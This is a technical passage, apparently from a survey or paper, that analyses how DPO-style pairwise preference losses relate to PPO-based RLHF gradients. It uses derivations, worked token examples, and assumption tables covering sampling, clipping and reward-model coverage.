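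$$-\log\sigma(\rho) + \Big(q_w - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \Big(q_l + \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

Cal-DPO's two squared terms have the same form as SPPO's, so its loss equals a function of $\rho$ plus $\frac12(q_w + q_l)^2$. Only the last term breaks the condition. With the 8B model, Cal-DPO scored 5 points below IPO, which also uses a squared loss with a target. The two losses also depend on $\rho$ differently, so the extra term may not explain the whole gap. Running Cal-DPO with only that term removed would show how much of the gap it causes.

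#### Why pairwise losses might do better

Gorbatovski and colleagues propose an explanation based on the same property as the shift test. The derivatives of a pairwise loss with respect to the two scores add up to zero, so the loss does not directly push all the scores for a prompt up or down together. A pointwise loss generally does, and it keeps pushing a good answer's score up and a bad one's down even when their order is already right. In their view, this uses up capacity that the model could have used for harder pairs. A model that is very capable relative to its task has capacity to spare, and a very weak one cannot learn the harder pairs under either type of loss, so the difference between the losses should be largest for models between these extremes.

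A toy ranking task in the early version fits this account. In a network with hidden dimension 1, pairwise and pointwise training reached test accuracies of 0.44 and 0.42. With dimension 3, they reached 0.89 and 0.71. The gap widened with capacity, although a network this small is only a loose model of a language model with billions of parameters.

The early version also proves that the distinction fades as $\beta$ approaches zero. In losses such as NCA and APO-Zero, $\beta$ multiplies every log-ratio, so when $\beta$ is very small, every sigmoid is close to one half. The two answers then get nearly equal and opposite weights, and the gradient on a pair points in the same direction as DPO's. The theorem covers SimPO only because the paper writes all probabilities as length-averaged. As published, SimPO averages over length and DPO does not, so their gradients on a pair of answers with unequal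 lengths generally point in different directions at any $\beta$.

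## Why the PPO gradient is not a function of a logit difference

The losses examined so far depend on the probabilities that the model gives to one or two particular answers. At the policy stage of RLHF, PPO uses the reward model's scores for answers that the model being trained generates during training, rather than recorded answers. The resulting gradient fails both the token condition and the completion condition.

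### One round of PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues designed PPO for problems such as simulated robot control, in which an agent repeatedly takes an action and collects a reward (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). *Back to Basics* (2024) describes how PPO is usually applied to language models. Each token is an action, which the model chooses given the prompt and the tokens so far.

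A round starts with a frozen copy of the current policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, which writes an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to each prompt in a batch. The reward model gives each finished answer a single score, $R(x,y)$. The training code then computes a reward for every token:

$$r_t = -\beta\,\big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big] + \begin{cases} R(x,y) & t = T \\ 0 & t < T \end{cases}$$

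The first part is the KL penalty. Developers usually spread it over all the tokens and add the reward model's score only at the end, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) plots a summarisation example in which the last token gets a score of 4.50 and the others get only their penalties. The penalty becomes a small bonus for any token that the policy makes less likely than the reference model does.

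A value network then estimates, from the unfinished answer, how much reward is still to come. Let $V_t$ be its estimate just before token $t$, with $V_{T+1} = 0$. The advantage of token $t$ is

$$A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

The setting $\lambda$ ranges from 0 to 1. At $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is the reward collected from token $t$ onwards, minus the estimate $V_t$. At $\lambda = 0$, it depends only on the immediate reward and the change in the estimate. The table shows the calculation for a three-token answer with a score of 1 and $\beta = 0.05$, a value used in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024).

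| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 (end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\log \pi_{\mathrm{old}} - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Reward $r_t$ | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Value estimate $V_t$ | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Advantage at $\lambda = 1$ | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Advantage at $\lambda = 0$ | 0.28 | −0.09 | 0.27 |

The second token's advantage is positive at one setting of $\lambda$ and negative at the other, so the choice of $\lambda$ can determine whether training raises or lowers the token's probability.

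Finally, the code updates the policy by maximising the clipped objective, summed over the tokens of the sampled answers:

$$\sum_t \min\big(\omega_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\omega_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big), \qquad \omega_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The importance ratio $\omega_t$ starts at 1 and changes as the policy moves away from the frozen copy $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest limit. Training also fits the value network to the rewards the answers received, by squared error. After several gradient steps on the same answers, the updated policy becomes the new $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ and generates a new batch of answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT's training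 used $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.02$, and split each batch of 512 answers into eight parts for a single pass. Clipping therefore could not affect the first of the eight steps, when every ratio was still 1.

### The gradient at one position

Let $p_k$ be the current policy's probability for token $k$ at position $t$. The derivative of $\omega_t$ is $\omega_t$ times the derivative of the sampled token's log-probability. The clipped objective therefore has this derivative in each logit:

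$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_k} = I_t\, \omega_t\, A_t\, \big(\mathbf{1}[k = y_t] - p_k\big)$$

The bracket is $1 - p_k$ for the sampled token and $-p_k$ for every other token. The switch $I_t$ is 0 when clipping takes effect, either because $A_t > 0$ and $\omega_t > 1+\varepsilon$ or because $A_t < 0$ and $\omega_t < 1-\varepsilon$. Otherwise it is 1. The gradient with respect to the hidden state is $I_t\,\omega_t A_t\,(e_{y_t} - \bar e_t)$, where $\bar e_t$ is the average output vector, weighted by the current probabilities.

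The softmax gives every token a positive probability, so the PPO loss has a non-zero derivative with respect to every logit in the vocabulary unless the advantage is zero or clipping binds. The token condition allows non-zero derivatives for only two logits.

The multiplier also has a different source. In DPO it is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\rho)$, which the code can compute from the two answers' log-probabilities. In PPO it is the advantage, which comes from the reward model, the KL penalties and the value network. If the reward model's score for an answer changes from 1 to −1, the advantages can change sign even though no logit has changed.

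Clipping makes the PPO gradient depend on $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the policy that sampled the tokens, whereas DPO does not use $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage and a probability of 0.5 under $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ stops contributing to the gradient once its probability exceeds 0.6. It still contributes if its probability falls to 0.35, because Schulman and colleagues chose the minimum in the objective so that clipping ignores only changes that would improve the objective.

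### An example with three tokens

Take a vocabulary of three tokens, one-token answers and no KL penalty. The policy gives the tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The expected reward is 0.5, so with an exact baseline the advantages are 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. At the first gradient step, each possible sample gives a different gradient:

| Sampled token | Chance | Advantage | Gradient in the three logits |
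|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.25, −0.15, −0.10) |
| Second | 0.3 | −0.5 | (0.25, −0.35, 0.10) |
| Third | 0.2 | −0.5 | (0.25, 0.15, −0.40) |
| Average | | | (0.25, −0.15, −0.10) |

If the policy samples the second token, the step raises the third token's logit, although both tokens have a reward of 0. On average, both logits fall in proportion to the tokens' probabilities.

When the first token is preferred to the second, with $\beta = 1$ and $\rho = 0$, DPO moves the logits along $(0.5, -0.5, 0)$. The third token's logit does not change because that token is not in the pair.

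Raising the third logit alone by $\log 6$, or about 1.79, changes the probabilities to 0.25, 0.15 and 0.60. The logit difference between the first two tokens is unchanged, and so is the DPO gradient. The average PPO gradient becomes $(0.1875, -0.0375, -0.15)$, so the third token's logit now falls four times as fast as the second's. The average PPO gradient is therefore not a function of the difference between the first two logits.

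The baseline changes the individual rows of the table but not their average. Without it, the first token's advantage would be 1 and the others' 0, so only samples of the first token would produce a nonzero gradient, $(0.5, -0.3, -0.2)$. Half of the samples are of that token, so the average would be the same as before. In their survey, Wang and colleagues prove in general that subtracting any number that does not depend on the sampled token leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities sum to 1.

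#### The shared objective already fails

The failure comes from the objective that RLHF and DPO share, before any of PPO's own machinery. For one-token answers, define $f_k = r_k - \beta\log(p_k/\pi_{\mathrm{ref},k})$, where $r_k$ is now the reward of token $k$. The objective and its derivatives are

$$J = \sum_k p_k f_k, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_k} = p_k\,(f_k - J)$$

Each $f_k$ also depends on the logits through its logarithm, but those contributions cancel in the sum. Wang and colleagues use the same cancellation to show that one can treat the KL penalty as a fixed reward when differentiating.

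If $J$ depended only on the difference between the first two logits, its derivative with respect to a third token's logit would be zero at every setting of the logits, so $f_3$ would always equal $J$. But as $p_3$ approaches zero, $f_3$ grows without limit while $J$ stays bounded. The objective therefore fails the token condition whenever $\beta$ is positive and the vocabulary has more than two tokens, whatever the rewards are. Without the penalty, it fails unless all the rewards are equal. DPO seeks the optimum of this objective by following the gradient of a different loss.

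#### Two tokens

With only two tokens, $p_1 = \sigma(z_1 - z_2)$, so every function of the probabilities depends only on the logit difference. In the example without a KL penalty, the average PPO gradient is

$$p_1(1-p_1)(r_1 - r_2)\,(1, -1)$$

The PPO gradient has the same direction as the DPO gradient when the first token is preferred and has the higher reward, but its size depends differently on the policy's probabilities. Suppose the reward gap is 1, $\beta = 1$ in DPO and the reference model gives each token a probability of 0.5. DPO's weight is then $1 - p_1$, while PPO's is $p_1(1-p_1)$. If the policy gives the better token a probability of 0.01, DPO's weight is 0.99 and PPO's is 0.0099. The extra factor $p_1$ arises because PPO trains on the policy's own samples, which in this example rarely include the better token.

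Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, but at some positions the model puts nearly all its probability on two of them. The average gradient with respect to each other token's logit is then small, because it is proportional to that token's probability, so the two-token formula can be a reasonable approximation.

### Whole completions

At positions after the two completions first diverge, DPO's gradient also involves the logits of the entire vocabulary, so for long answers the number of logits in the gradient does not distinguish DPO from PPO. The methods differ in whether the loss is a function of the margin between the completions' total log-probabilities.

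The clipped objective is not even a function of the total log-probabilities. In the three-token answer above, the advantages are 0.46, 0.18 and 0.27. Starting from $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, raising the first token's log-probability by 0.1 and lowering the second's by 0.1 leaves the total unchanged but increases the objective by 0.031. Wang and colleagues note that DPO's gradient gives every token of an answer the same weight, while the weights in PPO's gradient vary from token to token.

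A version of PPO with one advantage per answer would still not depend only on the margin. Suppose the policy writes two answers to the same prompt, with advantages of 0.8 and 0.3. The gradient then pushes both log-probabilities up, by different amounts. The gradient of a function of the margin would give them equal and opposite weights, so it would push one up and the other down.

The set of answers also changes during training, since each round draws new ones from the updated policy. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, looked for effects of this in training runs on the open model Pythia-2.8B. They took the fully trained model's answers to a separate set of questions and measured whether each step of the run had made those answers more likely. DPO's steps did so throughout, while PPO's had a slightly negative effect, close to zero, which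 they attribute to targets that keep moving as the policy explores. Noisy gradients would also give values near zero, so this result alone doesn't establish their explanation, though noise less naturally explains a consistently negative value.

They also sorted tokens into thirds by the absolute value of the advantage. The top third had a negative average advantage, and removing those tokens from training lowered the model's win rate. So the differences in weight between tokens affected the trained model as well as the form of the gradient.

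### The reward model and the policy step

It is easy to get the impression that RLHF depends on a difference, because part of it does. The reward model's Bradley-Terry loss passes the shift test with rewards as the scores. The reward model has a single output vector $v$ in place of the vocabulary's output vectors, so for final hidden states $h_w$ and $h_l$ the reward difference is

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \langle v,\, h_w - h_l \rangle$$

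The loss on human comparisons uses two hidden states and one output vector, whereas a token-logit difference, $\langle h, e_a - e_b \rangle$, uses one hidden state and two output vectors. Both hidden states in the loss come from a network separate from the policy, so the loss contains no policy logits.

This loss does not determine the zero point of the rewards, so the InstructGPT developers added a constant to the reward model's output to make human-written demonstrations score 0 on average before PPO began. One constant cannot remove offsets that vary from prompt to prompt, so the value network has to learn them.

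Policy optimisation has a related invariance: adding the same constant to every reward does not change the average gradient. Adding 100 to all three rewards in the earlier example leaves it at $(0.25, -0.15, -0.10)$. Without a baseline, however, a sample of the first token would now contribute $(50.5, -30.3, -20.2)$ and a sample of the second $(-50, 70, -20)$, so a small batch would give a very poor estimate of the average. The shift test applies to the policy's log-probabilities rather than the rewards, and PPO fails it.

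Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, where they classify training methods by what each loss is meant to match. They group PPO-based RLHF with methods that fit the policy to a target distribution over all answers. Other losses in their scheme fit rewards, reward differences or preference probabilities, and they relate DPO to the last of these.

### Which departures are essential

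REINFORCE, an older and simpler policy-gradient algorithm, samples an answer and multiplies the gradient of its log-probability by its reward. It needs no value network, clipping or separate token weights. Its gradient at one position is a reward times the same bracketed term as in the PPO formula, so comparing the two algorithms shows which departures from a logit difference are specific to PPO.

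| Departure from the condition | Essential? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No fixed preference pair | Yes | The objective averages over all the answers the policy might give |
| Every vocabulary logit enters | Yes, with more than two tokens | Changing any token's probability changes the average |
| Weights come from rewards | Yes | The objective maximises reward |
| A value network supplies a baseline | No | It reduces noise, and an exact baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged |
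| Weights vary by token | No | One weight can serve the whole answer |
| Answers come from the changing policy | Yes | The average is over the current policy's answers |
| Clipping switches terms off | No | A KL penalty or smaller steps can also limit updates |

One can write the average gradient as a sum over pairs of answers, but each pair's weight depends on the policy's probabilities for both answers, so no single logit difference determines the gradient.

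Gaikwad leaves PPO out of Opal's framework because it lacks explicit pairs, its gradient estimates depend on the baseline, and its importance ratios involve the probabilities of full responses. The last two reasons don't apply to the expected gradient of the original objective, because the choice of baseline changes the estimates but not their expectation, and every importance ratio equals 1 when there is one update per batch.

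Schulman and colleagues tested alternatives to clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82. A penalty on the KL divergence from the previous policy averaged 0.74 at its best setting, and the version with neither averaged −0.39, mainly because of a very poor result on one task. So some limit on the updates was important when reusing samples, but it didn't have to be clipping. The policies were small networks controlling robots, so these scores are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a language model.

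*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) also considers the version of PPO that replaces clipping with a KL penalty in the language-model setting. The gradient of this version is still not a function of a logit difference, because the penalty $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}} \,\|\, \pi)$ has the derivative $p_k - p_{\mathrm{old},k}$ in each logit, which is non-zero for every token whose probability has changed since sampling. This penalty is separate from the one in the token rewards, which measures divergence from the fixed reference model.

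Developers also differ in how they set up the parts that supply the weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that many initialise the value network from the reward model, as was done for InstructGPT, while others initialise it from the supervised model or randomly. Some early implementations adjusted $\beta$ during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, whereas *Unpacking DPO and PPO* keeps it fixed at 0.05, or at 0.0325 with larger reward models. PPO-max, a recipe from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), normalises and clips rewards using the mean and variance of earlier rewards, so the weight on an answer also depends on the rewards for previous answers.

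The training objectives for PPO-max and the main InstructGPT models also include a supervised term on ordinary pretraining text, to keep performance on standard language tasks from dropping. For InstructGPT, this term had a coefficient of 27.8. Like the supervised terms in CPO and SLiC-HF, it depends on more than a margin, but it raises the probability of text unrelated to the answers being scored.

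## Assumptions under which PPO-based RLHF can be approximated by a difference

The expected gradient of the RLHF objective is an average over pairs of answers, each contributing a difference between two log-probability gradients, though it is not a function of a logit difference. If clipping is inactive and a few other conditions hold, PPO's expected gradient is also the gradient of a squared loss on $\rho$. DPO's gradient is proportional to PPO's expected gradient, to first order, when the pairs come from the current policy and the reward differences are small.

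### The policy gradient as an average over pairs

Consider first a policy with one reward $r(y)$ per answer and no KL penalty. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y)\big]$$

The average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y)$ by itself is zero, because $\pi\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi = \nabla_\theta \pi$ and the probabilities always sum to 1.

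Now draw a second answer $y'$ independently from the same policy, with reward $r'$. Since $r'$ is independent of $y$, the product $r'\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y)$ averages to zero, and so does $r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y')$. This gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi}\Big[\tfrac12 (r - r')\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y')\big)\Big]$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms the equation. The two products that match an answer with its own reward each average to $\nabla_\theta J$, and the two cross products average to zero.

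In the earlier example with three one-token answers, the probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the rewards 1, 0 and 0. Two independent draws give the first and second tokens, in either order, with probability $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.30$. The reward difference is 1, so this pair contributes half of 0.30, or 0.15, times the difference between the two gradients. The first and third tokens contribute 0.10 in the same way, and the second and third contribute nothing because their rewards are equal. In the three logits,

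$$0.15\,(1, -1, 0) + 0.10\,(1, 0, -1) = (0.25, -0.15, -0.10)$$

which is the average PPO gradient found before. Each pair's contribution meets the token condition, since the log-partition terms cancel within the pair. The rest of the vocabulary enters through the coefficients, which depend on how often the policy draws each pair. Raising the third logit by $\log 6$, as in the earlier test, changes them to 0.0375 and 0.15.

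The formula also uses each answer's reward as the baseline for the other. The group-based method RLOO uses the same weights when it samples two answers per prompt.

### The KL penalty and a squared loss

The KL penalty changes the reward to $r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$, and one can treat the penalty as fixed when differentiating. Write $\delta r = r(y) - r(y')$, and let $\rho$ be the reference-relative margin of $y$ over $y'$, whichever of them a judge would prefer. The difference between the two penalised rewards is $\delta r - \beta\rho$, so

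$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi}\big[\tfrac12(\delta r - \beta\rho)\, \nabla_\theta \rho\big]$$

This is a gradient step on the loss

$$L = \frac{1}{4\beta}\,(\beta\rho - \delta r)^2, \qquad -\nabla_\theta L = \tfrac12(\delta r - \beta\rho)\, \nabla_\theta \rho$$

provided that the pairs come from the current policy and the code does not differentiate through the sampling. For a given pair, the loss depends on the policy only through $\rho$, so it passes the shift test. Training stops pushing on a pair when $\beta\rho = \delta r$, the margin at which the policy exactly expresses the reward difference.

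The link between squared losses and policy gradients predates DPO. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) uses a squared loss to fit a policy's log-ratio plus a value estimate to the reward of a single answer, and shows that the gradient splits into a policy gradient and a gradient for the value estimate. The value estimate cancels when the loss compares pairs of answers. Tang and colleagues derive the case without rewards, where the gradient of a squared loss on $\rho$ matches that of the KL divergence up to a constant factor. The classification by Su and colleagues includes a squared loss on reward differences for on-policy pairs, which they show has the same target as fitting the policy directly to the optimal distribution.

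The gradients match, but a policy can have a lower loss and a worse objective. Averaged over on-policy pairs, the loss equals the variance of the penalised reward divided by $2\beta$, and this variance is small when a policy nearly always gives the same answer. Suppose the rewards are 1, 0 and 0, the reference model is uniform and $\beta = 0.1$. At the reference policy, the loss is 1.11 and the objective is 0.33. A policy that gives the second answer 99% of the time, and each of the others 0.5%, has a loss of 0.06 but an objective of −0.10, so a developer who chose between these checkpoints by loss would pick the worse policy.

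### On-policy IPO and regression on rewards

IPO has the same squared form, with a preference in place of a reward difference. Suppose a judge prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $p$. Averaging the IPO loss over the two possible labels gives, up to a constant,

$$\Big(\rho - \frac{p - \tfrac12}{\beta}\Big)^2$$

This is proportional to the squared loss above with $p - \tfrac12$ in place of $\delta r$. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* proves the corresponding result for IPO on pairs from the current policy. The expected gradient has the direction of a policy gradient in a game where the policy tries to beat a frozen copy of itself, with a KL penalty for leaving the reference model. At the solution, the policy satisfies

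$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{p(y \succ \pi)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $p(y \succ \pi)$ is the chance that $y$ beats an answer from $\pi$. Since $\pi$ appears on both sides, no fixed reward function need give the same policy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $p - \tfrac12$ is about $\delta r/4$ for nearly equal answers, so on-policy IPO then behaves like RLHF with the same rewards and a $\beta$ four times as large. For answers of very different quality the targets separate, as in the earlier comparison of IPO and DPO margins.

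Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, replace policy optimisation with regression on actual rewards. In each round the current policy $\pi_t$ writes one answer to every prompt, and a second answer comes either from $\pi_t$ or from a fixed dataset. The new policy minimises

$$\bigg(\frac{1}{\eta}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_t(y')}\Big] - \delta r\bigg)^2$$

In REBEL's loss, $1/\eta$ replaces $\beta$ and the previous policy replaces the fixed reference model. The log-ratios are zero at the start of a round, so with two on-policy answers the first gradient step is the pairwise policy gradient times a constant. Later steps on the same answers get smaller as the difference between the log-ratios, scaled by $1/\eta$, approaches the reward difference. Because the loss has this target for each pair, REBEL does not need the clipping that PPO needs to limit later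 steps.

Gao and colleagues also relate the regression to the natural policy gradient, which multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of a matrix. This matrix measures how strongly each change in the weights alters the policy's probabilities. Replacing the log-ratios with a linear approximation and solving the resulting least-squares problem gives exactly this update. Computing the matrix would be impractical for a large language model, and ordinary gradient descent on REBEL's loss avoids it.

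Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, let the developer choose how to measure the distance between $\beta\rho$ and a scaled reward difference $\eta\,\delta r$, where $\eta$ is now just a scaling factor. The squared distance, with on-policy pairs and $\eta = 1$, has the gradient derived above. Another choice compares the preference probabilities that the two quantities imply and produces the pair weight

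$$\beta\big(\sigma(\eta\,\delta r) - \sigma(\beta\rho)\big)$$

DPO is the limit as the reward difference goes to infinity, because its label records only which answer won. With a finite reward difference, the loss has a finite target for the logit difference, as it does with label smoothing.

### From the squared loss to DPO

DPO's weight on a single labelled pair depends on which answer won, but its average depends on the reward difference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $y$ wins with probability $\sigma(\delta r)$ and the loss then pushes $\rho$ up with weight $\beta(1 - \sigma(\beta\rho))$. Otherwise it pushes $\rho$ down with weight $\beta\sigma(\beta\rho)$. The expected weight is

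$$\beta\big(\sigma(\delta r) - \sigma(\beta\rho)\big) \approx \frac{\beta}{4}\,(\delta r - \beta\rho)$$

The approximation uses $\sigma(u) \approx \tfrac12 + u/4$, which is accurate near $u = 0$. To first order, DPO's expected weight is therefore $\beta/2$ times the policy gradient's weight.

| $\delta r$ | $\beta\rho$ | $\sigma(\delta r) - \sigma(\beta\rho)$ | $(\delta r - \beta\rho)/4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
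| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.074 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.231 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.482 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.006 | 0.075 |

A reward difference of 0.4 corresponds to 60% agreement among judges, and a difference of 4 to 98%. In the last row, the approximation fails even though the remaining error, $\delta r - \beta\rho$, is small. DPO gives that pair less than a tenth of the linear weight because the sigmoid is nearly flat at 4. The two weights always have the same sign and are both zero at $\beta\rho = \delta r$, so each pair has the same target under either weighting. The total gradients can still point in different directions, because DPO gives pairs with large reward differences relatively less influence.

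In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) show that changing how pairs are sampled can compensate for the flat parts of the sigmoid. When $\delta r$ and $\beta\rho$ are close, the sigmoid gap is approximately $\sigma'(\beta\rho)(\delta r - \beta\rho)$, where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the sigmoid. Their sampler, PILAF, either takes both answers from the current policy, or takes one from a distribution that exaggerates the policy's departure from the reference model and the other from a distribution that reduces it. It mixes these two options so that each pair's frequency is proportional to $\pi(y)\,\pi(y')/\sigma'(\beta\rho)$, which cancels the slope. The DPO gradient on these pairs then matches the gradient of the RLHF objective, apart from a scale factor for each prompt and an error term that is second order in $\delta r - \beta\rho$.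 Shi and colleagues warn that this error can be large when the rewards have a wide range or the policy fits them badly.

### The list of assumptions

The first four assumptions below connect PPO to the squared loss, and the last two are needed to get from there to DPO.

| Assumption | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| One total reward per completion, with no bias in the token weights | Tokens in one answer get different average weights, so the gradient of the whole answer's log-probability no longer factors out |
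| Both answers come from the current policy | Pairs have the wrong frequencies, so the average gradient can change direction |
| The baseline does not depend on the sampled action | The baseline's contribution no longer averages to zero |
| Clipping is inactive | One side of a pair can drop out |
| Reward differences are small, or the loss is squared | The sigmoid gives large differences too little weight |
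| Reward differences equal the log-odds of the judges' choices | PPO and DPO aim at different margins |

PPO gives each token its own advantage, but at $\lambda = 1$ these token weights affect only the noise in the gradient. Each advantage is then the reward from that token onwards minus a value estimate that depends only on the preceding text, and neither leaving out earlier rewards nor subtracting this estimate changes the expected gradient. The same is true at any $\lambda$ if the value network is exact. With a smaller $\lambda$ and an imperfect value network, the weights are biased and the pairwise formula holds only approximately. Sun and colleagues say that their framework does not cover PPO because its per-token advantages seem to violate the first assumption.

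The second assumption fails whenever training reuses answers from an older policy. According to *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026), the gradient of the regularised return then includes the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's. A plain regression loss lacks this ratio. A fixed dataset can be much further from the current policy than an older policy's answers are. In the three-token example, a dataset containing only the first two tokens gives a gradient along $(1, -1, 0)$, however probable the third token is.

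The pairwise formula uses the second answer's reward as a baseline for the first, so the two answers must be drawn independently. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues instead sample five answers from the policy and train on the best and the worst. This makes the reward differences larger, but the two answers are no longer independent, so the expected update is no longer the policy gradient.

Clipping breaks the symmetry between the answers. Suppose earlier steps on the same batch have raised the first token's probability from 0.5 to 0.62. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, samples of that token no longer contribute to the gradient, while samples of the second token still lower its probability. The pair's gradient then comes only from the second token, and its component for the third token's logit is non-zero. The assumption always holds at the first step on each batch.

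PPO and DPO have different targets when the reward model is inaccurate. If the reward model assigns a difference of 1 to a pair of responses, but only 60% of judges prefer the higher-scored one, PPO's target is $\beta\rho = 1$, while DPO's target, with enough labels for that pair, is $\beta\rho \approx 0.4$.

### A shared optimum is a separate claim

The claim that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum concerns the end point of training rather than individual gradients, and it does not require small reward differences. If judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO's expected loss is lowest when $\beta\rho = \delta r$ on every pair in the data. This condition identifies the RLHF optimum $\pi^*$ only if the data cover enough answers and the policy can represent $\pi^*$.

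As an example of missing coverage, suppose three answers have rewards 1, 0 and 0, the reference model is uniform, $\beta = 1$, and the data compare only the first two answers. The RLHF optimum gives the answers probabilities 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212. The DPO loss is minimised whenever the first answer is $e$ times as likely as the second, so a policy that gives the third answer a probability of 0.99 can also minimise it. Gao and colleagues measure coverage by the largest ratio $C$ between an answer's probability under a comparison policy and its probability in the data. They prove that after $T$ rounds, the best of REBEL's policies falls short of the comparison policy by at most an amount of order $\sqrt{1/T} + \sqrt{C\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the average squared error of the regression. If the data never include an answer that the comparison policy might give, $C$ is infinite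 and the bound gives no guarantee.

#### When the policy cannot represent the optimum

*RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) shows that a policy's shortfall on the RLHF objective equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. RLHF therefore minimises this KL divergence over the policies that a model can represent. A regression loss minimises the squared error on its training answers, and *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* points out that the two can have different minimisers.

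Suppose a model has three possible answers and must give the second and third the same probability. Let $t$ be the first answer's log-probability minus theirs. The rewards are 4, 0 and 4, the reference model is uniform and $\beta = 1$. The first answer's reward exceeds the other two by 4 and 0, and RLHF sets $t$ to the average of these differences, which is 2. DPO instead averages the corresponding preference probabilities, 0.982 and 0.5, to get 0.741, which gives $t = 1.05$ because the sigmoid of 1.05 is 0.741. The RLHF objective is 3.14 at $t = 2$ and 3.04 at $t = 1.05$. Drawing pairs from the current policy does not change the DPO solution, because the second and third answers are always equally likely, so the first is compared with each equally often. The squared loss on on-policy pairs does give $t = 2$, since its gradient equals the RLHF gradient for any model.

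Shi and colleagues prove the general version, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. They measure each method by the RLHF objective under the true reward.

| | Policy class contains the optimum | Policy class does not |
|---|---|---|
| Reward class contains the true reward | Both reach the optimum | RLHF is at least as good |
| Reward class does not | DPO is at least as good | Either can be better |

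RLHF has the advantage when the reward class contains the true reward but the policy class does not contain the optimal policy, because it can learn the exact reward and then find the best available policy for it. Shi and colleagues show that DPO can be strictly worse in this case, even with the PILAF sampler. When only the policy class is sufficient, RLHF loses information in fitting the reward model, while DPO can fit the optimal policy directly. This case is plausible when the reward model is much smaller than the policy, as in InstructGPT, which used a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy. If neither class is sufficient but both can express the same reward differences, RLHF and DPO perform equally well, and DPO with on-policy pairs can outperform both.

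With limited data, the methods can differ even if both classes are adequate. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. From $n$ comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order $d/n$, whereas a reward model fitted with a limit on the number of features has an error of order $k \log d / n$, up to logarithmic factors. With $d = 1000$ and $k = 10$, the first expression is about 14 times the second. This result requires a sparse reward and a reward model that exploits the sparsity. Developers of large neural reward models do not usually design for this explicitly.

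#### Does the reference model have to rank the pair correctly?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence needs another assumption: the RLHF-optimal policy must itself prefer the answer that people prefer. The optimal policy's log-probability margin is the reference model's margin plus $\delta r/\beta$, so this requires

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)} > -\frac{\delta r}{\beta}$$

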